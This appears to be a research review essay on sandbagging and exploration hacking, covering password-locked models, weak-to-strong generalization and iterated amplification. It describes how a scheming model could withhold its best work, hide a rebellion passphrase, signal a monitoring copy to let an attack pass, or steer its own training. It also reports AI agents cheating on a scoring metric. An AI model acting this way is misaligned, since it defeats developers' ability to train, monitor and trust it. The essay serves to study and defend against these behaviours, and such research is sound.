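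If the stronger version holds, developers could get much useful work from models that are working against them. They could have a model look for security holes, flaws in their oversight, or evidence that another model is misaligned, and then confirm each finding themselves. The model could also help them check tasks they could not check alone, and they could then train models on those tasks. The exceptions limit how far they could trust the results, especially a report that no security holes are left.

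The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, and a checkable task provides a training signal to bring it out. Shulman's interviewer asked about spies on the Manhattan Project, who did real scientific work while serving another side. Shulman replied that nobody had connected the spies' nervous systems to their supervisors' praise, or changed their brains a little each time they happened to help the project. Training does something like this to a model.

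The analogy assumes that the model sometimes helps by accident, but Carlsmith's main doubt is about a model that never does. If the model submits only failed attempts at the blue banana, even when forced to vary them, the developers have no successful attempt to reward and cannot write one themselves. One critic thought this made the hypothesis false for reinforcement learning, and compared the model to a person who avoids nicotine addiction by never trying nicotine. The critic made an exception for a model that wants reward for its own sake, because the developers can tell it what earns reward and it has every reason to comply.

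### What "capable of" means

Another objection was that the hypothesis might be true by definition. Researchers often count a model as capable of a task if a little fine-tuning gets it to do the task. By that definition, the hypothesis means only that developers can train a model to do whatever they can train it to do.

In the discussion that followed, one proposal defined a model as capable of a task if it would start doing the task after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, say at most 1,000, by people who know how. The demonstrations can be hypothetical. Nobody is available to provide them for the blue banana, so it is unclear whether developers who can only check the screen could get the same performance, even with a much larger budget, such as 1% of the cost of the model's initial training.

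Fine-tuning is a poor test for a model that can steer its own training (gradient hacking). The proposal counts such a model as capable of a task if it would do the task whenever that served its goals. A model that conceals a security hole during testing and exploits it after release would count as capable of finding the hole all along. Carlsmith notes that a gradient-hacking model might be able to hold back even on tasks its overseers can perform.

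Developers who want to bring out a thousand abilities cannot spend this large budget, 1% of the initial training cost, on each one. Cheap attempts often fail for ordinary reasons, so a failure would be weak evidence that the model was holding back. The participant who raised this problem suggested working hard on ten abilities chosen at random and hoping that the model stops holding back on the rest. Whether this works depends on how training generalizes, which the definition does not settle.

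The word "checkable" raised a similar dispute. A very capable model might fake the blue banana, in the extreme case by tampering with what the developers see. Carlsmith answers that a task is checkable only if the people checking it can rule out such deception, and he expects they often can. One critic objected that this might leave few checkable tasks once models are good at faking success.

### The secret passphrase

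Some checkable tasks seem impossible to train for. The AI safety researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, whom Carlsmith cites, imagine a model with a secret slogan for an AI rebellion. The model would say the slogan only when it judged it was time for its copies to cause a catastrophe together. Any copy that read it would pass it on and begin to misbehave.

Developers could check whether they had found the slogan by showing the model's output to another copy and seeing whether that copy turned against the developers. They could then train the model to write innocent-looking text that had this effect. But the model could keep the slogan hidden by giving it a negligible chance of appearing in anything it wrote. If the slogan were ten words chosen at random from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^40 possibilities, too many for random variation in the model's output to plausibly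 produce it.

It is debatable whether this counts as sandbagging or as a hard search that the model declines to help with, and nobody knows whether real models would have such a slogan. Redwood Research still treats such secret signals as a practical concern, because developers may use one copy of a model to monitor another. One copy could use a signal known to both to tell the monitor to let an attack pass. Redwood also gives the example of testing whether a model could carry out large-scale sabotage. Such sabotage requires many copies to follow a consistent plan without sharing information, and a model that knows such a plan can choose not to follow it during the test.

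In both the passphrase and Linux security hole examples, the model knows which output would earn the reward, and that output is unlike anything it would write by accident. Redwood Research argues that exploration hacking is easiest when both conditions hold. The replies to the passphrase example concern tasks where at least one of these conditions doesn't hold, or where the model can't be sure what its overseers know.

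### The risk of being found out

If overseers know how to do a task, a model that withholds its best work risks being fine-tuned on a successful example, which may change the motives that led it to hold back. To preserve those motives, the model would therefore have to hold back only on tasks its overseers cannot do. According to Carlsmith, it may have trouble telling which tasks those are, because the overseers have help from other AI systems and can keep those systems from coordinating with it.

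Carlsmith acknowledges that, even given this reply, a model could hold back on tasks that nobody knows how to do. The reply shows only that doing so might be a mistake. The model would then be motivated by uncertainty about what its overseers know how to do, and training would matter mainly as a threat. The reply also applies to tasks that overseers can't check. A model might do its best on safety research that no human could produce or judge, as long as it thought its overseers might already know how to do it.

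In the discussion under *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking*, one commenter pointed out that a 5% risk of exposure could be well worth taking if the alternative was for the model to lose its values. Greenblatt replied that the risks add up when there are many things to withhold. If a model avoids 50 outputs and the overseers have an independent 5% chance of knowing each, there is a 92% chance that they know at least one. To keep the total risk at 5%, the model would have to be about 99.9% sure, for each output, that the overseers don't know it. But the chances may not be independent. A model with one good reason to think its overseers were ignorant of a whole field would face a much smaller total risk.

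The same commenter made a more basic objection about tasks beyond human ability. Human examples force a model to do at least as well as the humans, but it can still hold back above that level. It might even learn from the examples that performing like a human is a good way to hide. Training a model to a given level would therefore require a way to find outputs close to that level. The commenter proposed training methods that keep the model trying a wide range of strategies. Greenblatt replied that this would be enough only with unlimited data. It is easy to give every possible output some small probability, but the good ones need enough probability to appear in a training run of realistic length, as the table of attempts illustrates.

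The threat of being caught withholding work may be weakest on the tasks that matter most for safety. One of Carlsmith's examples is asking a model to report the circumstances in which it would try to seize power. Humans are unlikely to know the answer already. A model planning to seize power might also act as if humans didn't know the answer, because if they did, its plan would already have failed.

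### When the model does not know what to avoid

A model can reliably keep a password out of its output because it knows the password, but it may not know which research plan would work. A model that is trying to produce mediocre plans may therefore misjudge one and submit an excellent plan, which an overseer who recognizes its quality will reward.

The same sampling arithmetic now favours developers, because a model that rarely makes such mistakes will still probably make some in a long training run. A model that slips once in 10,000 attempts will slip about ten times in a run of 100,000. To have a 90% chance of never slipping in a run of that length, it must slip no more than about once in a million attempts.

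Withholding good work is harder still when the model's good and bad outputs are similar. Developers can add randomness to the model's choices, which may turn a deliberately weak answer into a strong one if the two differ only slightly. Training can also carry over between similar outputs, so rewarding a fairly good plan may make a very similar but better plan more likely. To reliably withhold the better plan, the model would have to avoid the fairly good one too and accept a lower score.

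A model could reduce these risks by always using the same approach, as in the earlier example of ten plausible ways of planning. But if it picked one of the ten at random, it would have a one-in-ten chance of picking the best one. The strategy also works only for making the model less useful, not for saving an ability for later.

A slip matters only if training can build on it. Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* refers to experiments with password-locked models, which were trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Reinforcement learning restored good performance with a reasonable, though not very small, number of attempts. This is encouraging, but the models probably did not understand that they were underperforming. A model that understood what the training was for might slip less often, or also avoid outputs similar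 to its slips.

### Would a scheming model hold back after training?

The model discussed so far holds back during training. A model might instead perform well throughout training and start holding back once deployed. Hebbar argues in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* that this might not happen even under conditions that seem to favour it. He imagines a schemer, a model that plays along with training to pursue its own aims later. In his scenario, holding back would serve those aims, the model can easily protect them from being changed by training, and the developers have taken no precautions.

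Hebbar's reason is that even a model that always works out how to earn the most reward will develop habits for particular situations. These habits sometimes override its explicit reasoning, and they do so at the right moments during training because training shaped them. Deliberately failing a real task is a new situation, but failure earned low reward in the most similar training situations, so the habit of doing well may override the model's long-term plan.

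He considers this less likely on harder problems, where the model has to rely more on general reasoning. These are also the kind of problems where people worry most about models doing surprisingly well. One reply was that developers might at least get a good picture of simpler abilities, such as which facts about biology a model knows. Another was that a model would get rid of its habits, if it could, once it noticed them working against its goals.

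The argument also depends on what training rewarded. On coding problems with good tests, a model may have practised actually solving the problem thousands of times. But if the overseer gave adequate and excellent research plans the same score, the model may have learned to write adequate ones. Strong performance in other fields would not show that the model is doing its best on research plans, because a scheming model might hold back in some fields and not in others, as Carlsmith notes in his essay on automating alignment research.

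### Which tasks are hard?

Redwood Research is highly uncertain about how hard it will be to prevent sandbagging, and expects the answer to vary by task. It is pessimistic about tasks where the model knows exactly what to avoid, such as revealing a secret signal. It is not too worried about models deliberately failing to live up to their potential, because a model that hasn't yet learned which actions work best will struggle to avoid them. Perhaps surprisingly, this means the abilities a model already has are harder to bring out than those it has yet to learn.

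The assessment assumes that developers take precautions and that the model makes mistakes they can exploit. It would be much less favourable for models that reason in internal numerical states instead of readable text. Training strong enough to stop a model from holding back might also teach it something new, which could make tests of dangerous abilities harder to interpret.

Research plans can fall into either group. If the model already knows why the training method in the opening example fails, it can leave the cause out of every plan, much as it could leave out a security hole. If it would have to discover the cause, it might write the best plan unintentionally. Perfect judges would reward that plan, making the model more likely to write others like it. The actual team would score it the same as an adequate plan, so training would not favor it.

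## Can a weaker model's work bring out more than the weaker model can do?

The team could show the model good plans instead of waiting for it to write one. The plans would have to come from a source the model does not control. One candidate is a trusted model, usually a weaker one, that its developers are confident is not working against them. The team would fine-tune the stronger model on research plans written by the trusted model. But if the trusted model can write only adequate plans, it isn't obvious how copying them could lead the stronger model to write the best one.

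### What copying guarantees

Fine-tuning works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For a prompt x and a demonstration y, the loss is

−log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. The loss falls as that probability rises, whether or not the model would ever have written y by itself, so exploration hacking is no defence against demonstrations.

With q for the quality of the demonstrations and c for the highest quality the model can imitate, the floor from the chess example is

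quality after training ≥ the lower of q and c

Redwood Research claims this only for inputs that roughly match those in the demonstrations. In the earlier table, the adequate plans had a true quality of 0.6 and the best plan had a true quality of 1. If the stronger model can imitate the trusted model's adequate plans, the team will get plans with a true quality of at least 0.6, but it isn't guaranteed anything better.

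With unlimited demonstrations, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the demonstrator's, mistakes included, so a student that copied perfectly would perform no better than its demonstrator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) makes the same point about a strong model that learns from a weak model's labels. A student can therefore surpass its teacher through fine-tuning alone only if it copies imperfectly and its departures from the teacher are improvements overall.

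A student can outperform its teacher if it fails to learn the teacher's random mistakes. Suppose the teacher is a trusted model that sorts research ideas into promising and unpromising ones and gets 70% right, making errors at random. A student that can tell which ideas are promising, but cannot predict the errors, reaches the lowest loss by giving the correct verdict a probability of 70% on every idea. If it then always reports the more likely verdict, it is right every time. But if the teacher approves every idea that uses a fashionable method, the student can learn to do the same. Real teachers are closer to the second case. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to correct than random errors spread evenly across examples.

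Demonstrations might also help a student that is holding back. A few might make it start trying before it has learned how good or bad the demonstrations are. Or they might get it to write passable work that reinforcement learning could then improve. Researchers have tested both possibilities with models they built to underperform.

### Models with a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) needed models with a hidden ability of known size. For most tasks, they fine-tuned a model with about seven billion parameters to do the task well and a much smaller one, Pythia-1B, to make a genuine but poor attempt at it. They then trained a third model, built from the same base as the capable one, to imitate both. It learned to answer like the capable model when the prompt began and ended with the password, "This problem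 is quite special, read it carefully!", and like the small model otherwise. Most of the prompts without the password contained a wrong one, such as "Fluffy rugs are the best."

The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. They used programming problems, competition maths, a task of explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. In their main experiments, the demonstrations for programming and maths came from GPT-4, which was much stronger than the model they were training.

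On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer contains so little information. On the code explanations, performance stayed well below what the model could do with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. They think the model could not imitate the reference explanations well, which would make this a case where c, not q, sets the floor. When they used the capable model's own answers as demonstrations, they recovered nearly all the hidden performance on every task.

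The effect also spread beyond the problems in the demonstrations. Maths demonstrations from one topic or difficulty level restored performance on the others. In a model locked on both programming and maths, demonstrations of one usually restored performance on the other. Transfer between the subjects in MMLU was less consistent. The unlocking mostly spread even when each domain had its own password, which the researchers had expected to prevent it.

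In another variation, the model learned to solve problems well in English, and badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. It had never seen a good answer in the Spanish format, but after a few demonstrations it produced good answers of its own. So few examples can hardly have taught it the mathematics, so they must have made it apply what it already knew.

### Weaker demonstrations

The GPT-4 experiments used good demonstrations, but the research team has only adequate ones. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried demonstrations from Llama-7B, which was better than the small model that the locked model imitates without its password, but worse than the locked model with it. The locked models trained on these demonstrations ended up better than Llama-7B, probably because they could not copy all of its errors. But they stayed below their performance with the password, often far below, and more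 demonstrations did not close the gap.

The researchers applied this to a test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to check for dangerous abilities. If Claude 3 had been hiding any, the test could have missed those beyond the earlier model's level.

If a few demonstrations make a model start trying, its performance should at first exceed the level of the demonstrations, then fall back toward it as the model learns from more training how good the demonstrations are. The researchers looked for this pattern and found it only in maths with Llama-7B's demonstrations, where the overshoot was small. Redwood Research's later account of the experiments describes any such effect as small and inconsistent.

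In one version of this test, the model had also learned to imitate the intermediate demonstrator when given a second password. This model matched the demonstrations faster and more closely than the others and overshot even less. Advanced models may be more like this one, because they will have been trained on a great deal of human and AI work and will be able to write at that level.

Slight gains over the small model's performance can be misleading in these experiments. On two of the four tasks, the locked model improved slightly when given a few examples from the small model it was already imitating. The researchers regarded this as a flaw in the locking and found a reliable fix only for MMLU. The effect is too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations.

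Weaker demonstrations were more promising as preparation for reinforcement learning. In expert iteration, the researchers collected 640 answers per round, scored each only as right or wrong, fine-tuned the model on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It did worse on maths, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never gets a competition problem right. Models locked to produce random text did not recover, since they had no good answers to reinforce.

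Fine-tuning the model first on a few answers from Pythia-7B, which is larger than Pythia-1B but still weak, often let reinforcement learning reach high performance in fewer steps. The paper calls this very helpful, while Redwood Research later called the results inconclusive but suggestive. The fine-tuning worked best when the researchers stopped it before performance on held-out problems peaked, possibly because copying the answers for longer made the model's attempts less varied.

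The sampling arithmetic from the previous section explains why even mediocre examples can be valuable. If they raise the probability of a good answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of seeing one falls from about 700,000 to 700. The examples don't have to include a good answer themselves. But someone still has to recognise the good answer, so this helps much more with checkable tasks than with research plans.

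Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why a real model's hidden abilities might be harder to reach. They had trained their models on high-quality answers to the same tasks they later tested, so good performance may have been unusually easy to draw out. The small model used to create the lock had learned from the capable one, which may have given reinforcement learning a head start. They also asked whether locks added by fine-tuning are shallow. In tiny networks trained on a toy task, a lock built in from the start could still be removed, but doing so took two to four times as much data.

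### Students that outperform their teachers

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied weak teachers without any deliberate underperformance. Humans may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and the researchers used a small model in place of the human. They fine-tuned it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct answers, and took its performance as the ceiling. They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

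PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance)

If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 50% when the student gets 70% right and zero when the student only matches the teacher.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Students almost always did better than their teachers, but the margin depended on the task.

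| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, each a choice between two answers | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

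The last task is the most relevant to the research team because it involves judging quality, and it had the worst results. A student that recovers a tenth of the gap would pass on most of its teacher's blind spots if it were used as a reward model. The researchers did not test this.

They also found that students copied some of their teachers' mistakes, though larger students copied fewer. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language benchmarks. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which an overseer of superhuman work would not have.

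For the language benchmarks, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the largest student, but slightly reduced the performance of smaller students.

A further experiment suggests that weak labels can bring out knowledge that does not show in the strong model's answers. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the correct answers to some of the benchmarks. The probe was right 72% of the time on the original strong model and 78% after that model was fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. So training on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though the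 model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

### A chain of intermediate models

Researchers have long proposed crossing a large capability gap in small steps, with each model supervising one slightly more capable than itself. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes to the final student.

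The chain recovered more of the gap than having the smallest model teach students directly, especially for the largest students. With direct teaching, accuracy eventually stopped improving as students got larger, but with the chain it kept rising.

The same method brought only small gains in preliminary tests on the language benchmarks, and none on the preference task. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense because in chess, students recovered less of the gap as it widened, which gave several small steps an advantage over one large one. On the other tasks, students recovered no less of a wide gap than of a narrow one, so dividing it could help little. The experiment made only one pass up a chain of fixed models, so it doesn't show whether gains would continue over many rounds.

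### Closing the measured gap

Later work recovered much more of the gap, partly by filtering the teacher's labels. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each maths problem ten times and kept only the problems on which its answers mostly agreed. They fine-tuned a strong model on these and used the fine-tuned model to answer the discarded problems, again keeping only consistent answers. They then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets.

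The second stage was useful because strict filtering removes the hard problems, so the student gets little practice with anything its teacher doesn't find easy. As the researchers tightened the filter on one dataset, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of problems about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

For Llama 3 70B, taught by the 8B version on a set of school-level maths problems, the method raised the PGR from 7% to 120%. Judging from these figures, the teacher solved about 74.8% of the problems and the supposed ceiling was about 80.4%, so the gain is smaller than it sounds because the whole gap was less than six percentage points. The student ended at 81.5%. A PGR above 100% also means that training on the correct answers had not brought out everything the model could do, so this usual measure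 of a model's full ability can be too low, even in maths.

Like averaging scores, filtering for consistency doesn't remove systematic errors. If a trusted model makes the same mistake each time, its ten answers will agree and pass the filter. The filter also requires counting matching answers, which is simple for a number at the end of a maths problem and much harder for a research plan.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with a weak teacher. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours in total) and reached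 0.97.

The agents' best method also transferred to other data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking maths answers and 0.47, twice the human result, in checking code. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. The researchers tried only one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude.

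The agents also had help that an overseer of superhuman work would not have. They could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and learn the PGR each time, which can only be calculated with the correct labels. They used this feedback to find good methods, and also to cheat. In the maths task, for example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher altogether. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Anthropic hopes that a method that works in general could later train models to judge fuzzy tasks, such as scoping research projects, but the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 is a reason for caution.

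Other recent work suggests that demonstrations can teach a way of working as well as particular answers. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that strong models improved at maths, programming and science after training on long worked solutions from a toy arithmetic game. These solutions sometimes helped more than varied maths problems without written reasoning. Weaker models tended to become wordier without improving. Performance outside the training domain dipped before it recovered, so a test early in training could have missed the gain. The result suggests that a strong model can learn something useful from examples far below its level, although an easy task is not the same as a weak demonstrator.

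### Why a willing student is limited evidence

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments had no reason to withhold their best work. They surpassed their teachers because they relied on their own understanding of the task where the labels were wrong or hard to copy. A model that is withholding its best work might keep withholding it in those cases. Roger and Greenblatt, who worked on the password experiments, note that Burns and colleagues started from base models, and warn that the results could be too optimistic about models that scheme. Redwood Research considers it dangerous to rely on this kind of generalization if a model may be scheming.

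Some of the methods that recovered the most may be the most exposed to this problem. One method the Claude agents found asks the strong model which reply it prefers, using several different prompts. It then estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong, corrects those labels, and trains the student on the result. Another searches the strong model's internal activity for a signal that stays consistent when the two replies swap places. Both methods get much of the missing information from the strong model itself. If that model deliberately gave misleading preferences, the first method could build the deception into the corrected labels. The second might be harder to mislead, but the experiment did not test either method against a model that was trying to mislead it.

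Burns and colleagues identify two further reasons for caution that apply even to honest students. First, their strong models had little experience of predicting what weaker models would say, whereas future models trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what humans will say, including their mistakes, so copying the overseer could be much easier than it was in the experiments. Second, the strong models had probably seen human-level answers to similar questions in their original training data. Nobody can have written superhuman answers for a model to learn from, so superhuman abilities may be harder to draw out. They did find that AlexNet, an old image classifier, could bring out better performance than its own in a newer vision model that had never seen a classification label, which is some evidence that weak supervision can also draw out abilities that were not demonstrated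 in training.

The password-locked models are a closer match because they did underperform. Roger and Greenblatt treat the results as moderate evidence that scheming models would struggle to sandbag on tasks like these. They think 100 optimal demonstrations would probably be enough to recover 95% of the performance a scheming model was hiding on a task as narrow as competition maths, at least for models with current architectures. The estimate assumes optimal demonstrations, which the team with the adequate plans does not have.

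They also note that their models had no control over what they learned from the demonstrations, whereas a scheming model might have some. They propose a harder test in which a red team tries to make the model resist by retraining it at intervals during training. The red team could choose how the model behaves on everything outside the training examples, as long as it still did well on those. Any method that passed this test would not depend on the model generalizing in a convenient way.

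### General disposition or local habit?

Training on adequate plans might make the model stop holding back on research plans in general. The team would then receive the best plan, even though it still couldn't tell that plan from an adequate one. This would get around the recognition gap because nobody would have to reward the best plan. Alternatively, the model might only learn to write adequate plans on prompts like the ones in training.

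Redwood Research divides this question into two decisions, whether to sandbag at all and whether to sandbag on a particular kind of input. Demonstrations certainly affect the second decision, but there is dispute over how often they affect the first.

The argument for a broad effect is that training must have changed something in the model if it used to hold back on certain inputs and no longer does. Training may have removed the motive for holding back, or at least weakened it in related situations. A narrow change would also be hard for the model to maintain. The model carries no memory from one prompt to the next, so each time it would have to work out whether the input resembles the demonstrations, predict what the demonstrator would write if so, and otherwise keep underperforming. It would have to do this consistently within a single forward pass, the computation that produces one piece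 of text, without writing out any reasoning.

However, demonstrations from a weaker trusted model may be easy for the student to spot. They may fall well below what the student can do, and it may recognise which text it could have written itself. During training, it might also consider whether an input is likely to come with demonstrations, and hold back if not. Training would then make it better at telling inputs with demonstrations from those without, but wouldn't change its decision to sandbag. The further the trusted model's work falls below the student's level, the more easily the student can treat it as a special case.

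In the password experiments, demonstrations in maths restored performance in programming even when each subject had its own password, which is evidence of a broad effect. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general difference between right and wrong answers was more prominent in the model than the difference in any one subject. But they had taught the model two ways of answering, one good and one bad, so it is not very surprising that both subjects improved together. If a model had a reason to do well in programming and badly in safety research, demonstrations in programming would be less likely to improve its safety research.

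If the effect is broad, it might also reinforce itself. Redwood Research describes a possible cascade in which a model that sandbags a little less tries more good approaches, training rewards them, and the model then sandbags even less. To stop this, the model would have to start showing some kinds of good work while reliably withholding others, and adjust the boundary after each change. Redwood Research sees some evidence against a rapid cascade in the number of attempts reinforcement learning needed in the password experiments, though those models weren't pursuing goals of their own.

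The choice of tasks for the demonstrations may matter for the research team. A model trained on adequate research plans learns to write adequate plans, whatever other effects the training has. Demonstrations as good as the model's best work, in fields where good work is easy to find, would avoid this problem, but they would help with research plans only if the effect carried over from those fields.

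### When the trusted model cannot write the reasoning

Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers can fine-tune them on demonstrations that include one. This works as long as a person or a trusted model can write reasoning that the model being trained can use. If future models reason in idiosyncratic English or in internal numerical states, the trusted model may be able to supply only the answers.

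In 2026, researchers tested ways of coping with this. They instructed the student, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-20b, to give plausible but wrong answers to Olympiad maths problems and to do its best on everything else. In most of the experiments, the trusted model, gpt-4.1-nano, provided demonstrations only for tasks on which the student was not holding back, such as competitive programming. This imitates cases where good answers to the task that matters are too expensive or impossible to get. In one version, the instruction to underperform was present during both training and testing. In the other, it appeared only at the test, so the student did not hold back during training.

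The researchers compared three approaches:

- Leave the student's reasoning blank and train it on the trusted model's answer.
- Let the student write its own reasoning, then train it to follow that reasoning with the trusted model's answer.
- Use reinforcement learning on the reasoning itself, rewarding the student for reasoning that makes the trusted model's answer more probable.

Letting the student reason first consistently made it perform worse, because its reasoning often disagreed with the trusted model's answer. In one case, the student planned to solve a programming problem by working out a table of prime factors in advance, but the trusted model's program used a different method. Training on such pairs teaches a model to ignore its own plans. Removing them largely eliminated the damage, while having the student reason at greater length increased it. Nobody could find and remove the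 conflicting examples if the student's reasoning were unreadable.

Rewarding the reasoning recovered close to full performance in the most favourable case, where the demonstrations were Olympiad answers from a cooperative version of the student. It failed when the answers came from gpt-4.1-nano. Results also varied a good deal between runs, and in some runs performance peaked and then suddenly dropped to zero.

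Leaving the reasoning blank worked best. When training included the instruction to underperform, programming demonstrations recovered a substantial part of the student's Olympiad performance. So did ordinary chat replies in the style of a pirate, which contain no mathematics. Neither worked when the instruction appeared only at the test. For that case, the researchers paired good programming solutions with requests to fail on purpose, hoping to teach the student to refuse such requests. This worked, but so did a control that used solutions that ignored requests to write code comments like a pirate.

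The researchers discount their own success mainly because of the control. Teaching the student to refuse sandbagging requests worked no better than teaching it to ignore pirates, though it should have if the training had made the student averse to sandbagging. They also gave the trained students harmless standing instructions, such as to say the word "cat" three times, and found that the students had become worse at following them. The students had stopped underperforming because they had stopped paying attention to their instructions, including the one to underperform. This effect would not help with a model that held back for its own reasons, without being told to.

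The researchers would have preferred to test models that had learned to sandbag through training, but the ones they built stopped sandbagging too easily, even after training on pirate talk. A scheming model could also exploit training with blank reasoning by performing well whenever its reasoning is blank, as in training, and holding back when it can reason. The researchers trained one model to do this, and blank-reasoning demonstrations stopped the behavior, but they do not consider that result conclusive.

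## Can trusted human-level models together rebuild the reward signal?

Copying a trusted model's adequate plans guarantees the research team only adequate plans. The team could instead strengthen the trusted side through amplification, for example by running a thousand copies of the trusted model for a week and giving them tools. Even if a single copy cannot distinguish the best plan from an adequate one, the group may be able to. If it can, the team can score the best plan higher, and training will favour it. If the group can write a better plan than any single copy could, the team can use that plan as a training demonstration, which raises the quality that copying guarantees.

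### What extra copies can add

The simplest way to use extra copies is to have them vote. If each copy picked the better of two plans 60% of the time and the copies made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of 101 copies would be right about 98% of the time. But copies of one model share their training and tend to be wrong about the same plans, and neither voting nor averaging many scores removes shared errors. Using several different models may reduce the overlap. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) merged the predictions of several weak models one small piece of text at a time, and report that a stronger student learned more from the combined output.

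Copies can also search for a rare success, such as a proof of some small result, since many attempts are more likely than one to include it. The group still has to recognize it, so this works only where checking an answer is easier than finding one. Tools can make checking easier. For example, a copy with a computer and a few days can run a small version of a proposed experiment instead of guessing from the research plan whether it will work.

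Extra copies help most when they can divide the work. Suppose a stronger model submits a thousand-step proof that no copy of the trusted model can follow as a whole. Each step cites the earlier lines it relies on, so the team can give one copy the step and those lines and ask whether the step follows. Combining the answers takes no judgement, because a proof is valid exactly when every step is.

If a copy notices a faulty step 90% of the time, three copies with independent errors will all miss it only once in a thousand. But if each copy wrongly objects to one valid step in a thousand, and three copies check every step, about 95% of valid proofs will draw at least one objection. Other copies would have to examine these objections before the team could reward valid proofs and reject ones with a hidden gap. The team can do this even if nobody involved understands the proof as a whole. Someone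 must also check that the proof establishes the result the team asked for.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, built a training method on this division of labour. A person, H, trains a model, X, to answer questions. Given a question, H asks a copy of X a smaller question that would help and reads the answer. After a fixed number of these subquestions, H answers the original one. The researchers call H and the copies working together Amplify(X), and they train X to predict Amplify(X)'s answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes this version as repeatedly training a model to imitate a person who has access to that model.

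At first X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones for X, X learns those answers too, and so on. If each question splits into five, an answer six levels up depends on 5^6, or 15,625, small questions, though H never handles more than five at a time. If all goes well, the final model approximates a very large team of copies of H. Because training copies only the answers, the model may find a more direct way to reach them than the team used.

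The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. According to Christiano and colleagues, even a small improvement, such as ten copies together performing 10% better than one, provides a useful training signal. The copies can also work one after another on problems that a human team could not do in parallel, and they have no office politics.

The researchers tested the method on five toy tasks. In one, the model receives a rule for rearranging 64 items and must output where a given item ends up after up to 63 applications. H can look up the result of a single application. To find the result of 40 applications, H asks where the item is after 20, then where an item starting there would be after another 20. The other tasks included finding the shortest path through a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions.

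Iterated amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, though it took about twice as much computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification needed so few examples because a second model learned to imitate H's splitting and did most of it.

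However, the researchers used a short program as H, and it could split every question correctly. The experiment shows that a model can learn a task without anyone scoring its final answers, if someone can divide the task. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show whether people can divide interesting real-world problems. Small mistakes by the copies also carry over into the answers built on them, which matters more as the number of rounds grows.

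### Helping the judge with critiques

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the same idea to improve scores. Developers first train a model on a helping task that people can judge, such as pointing out flaws. People then use that model to score harder work, and developers train a new model on those scores. The new model can help people score still harder work. A key assumption is that the help is easier to evaluate than the work. For example, confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it.

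At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the first step in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to summarize one aspect of a text and to critique such summaries. They then asked people to list as many flaws in a summary as they could, with or without eight critiques from the best model. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. For summaries that the model had written itself, the critiques raised the share in which people found a flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered people's average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

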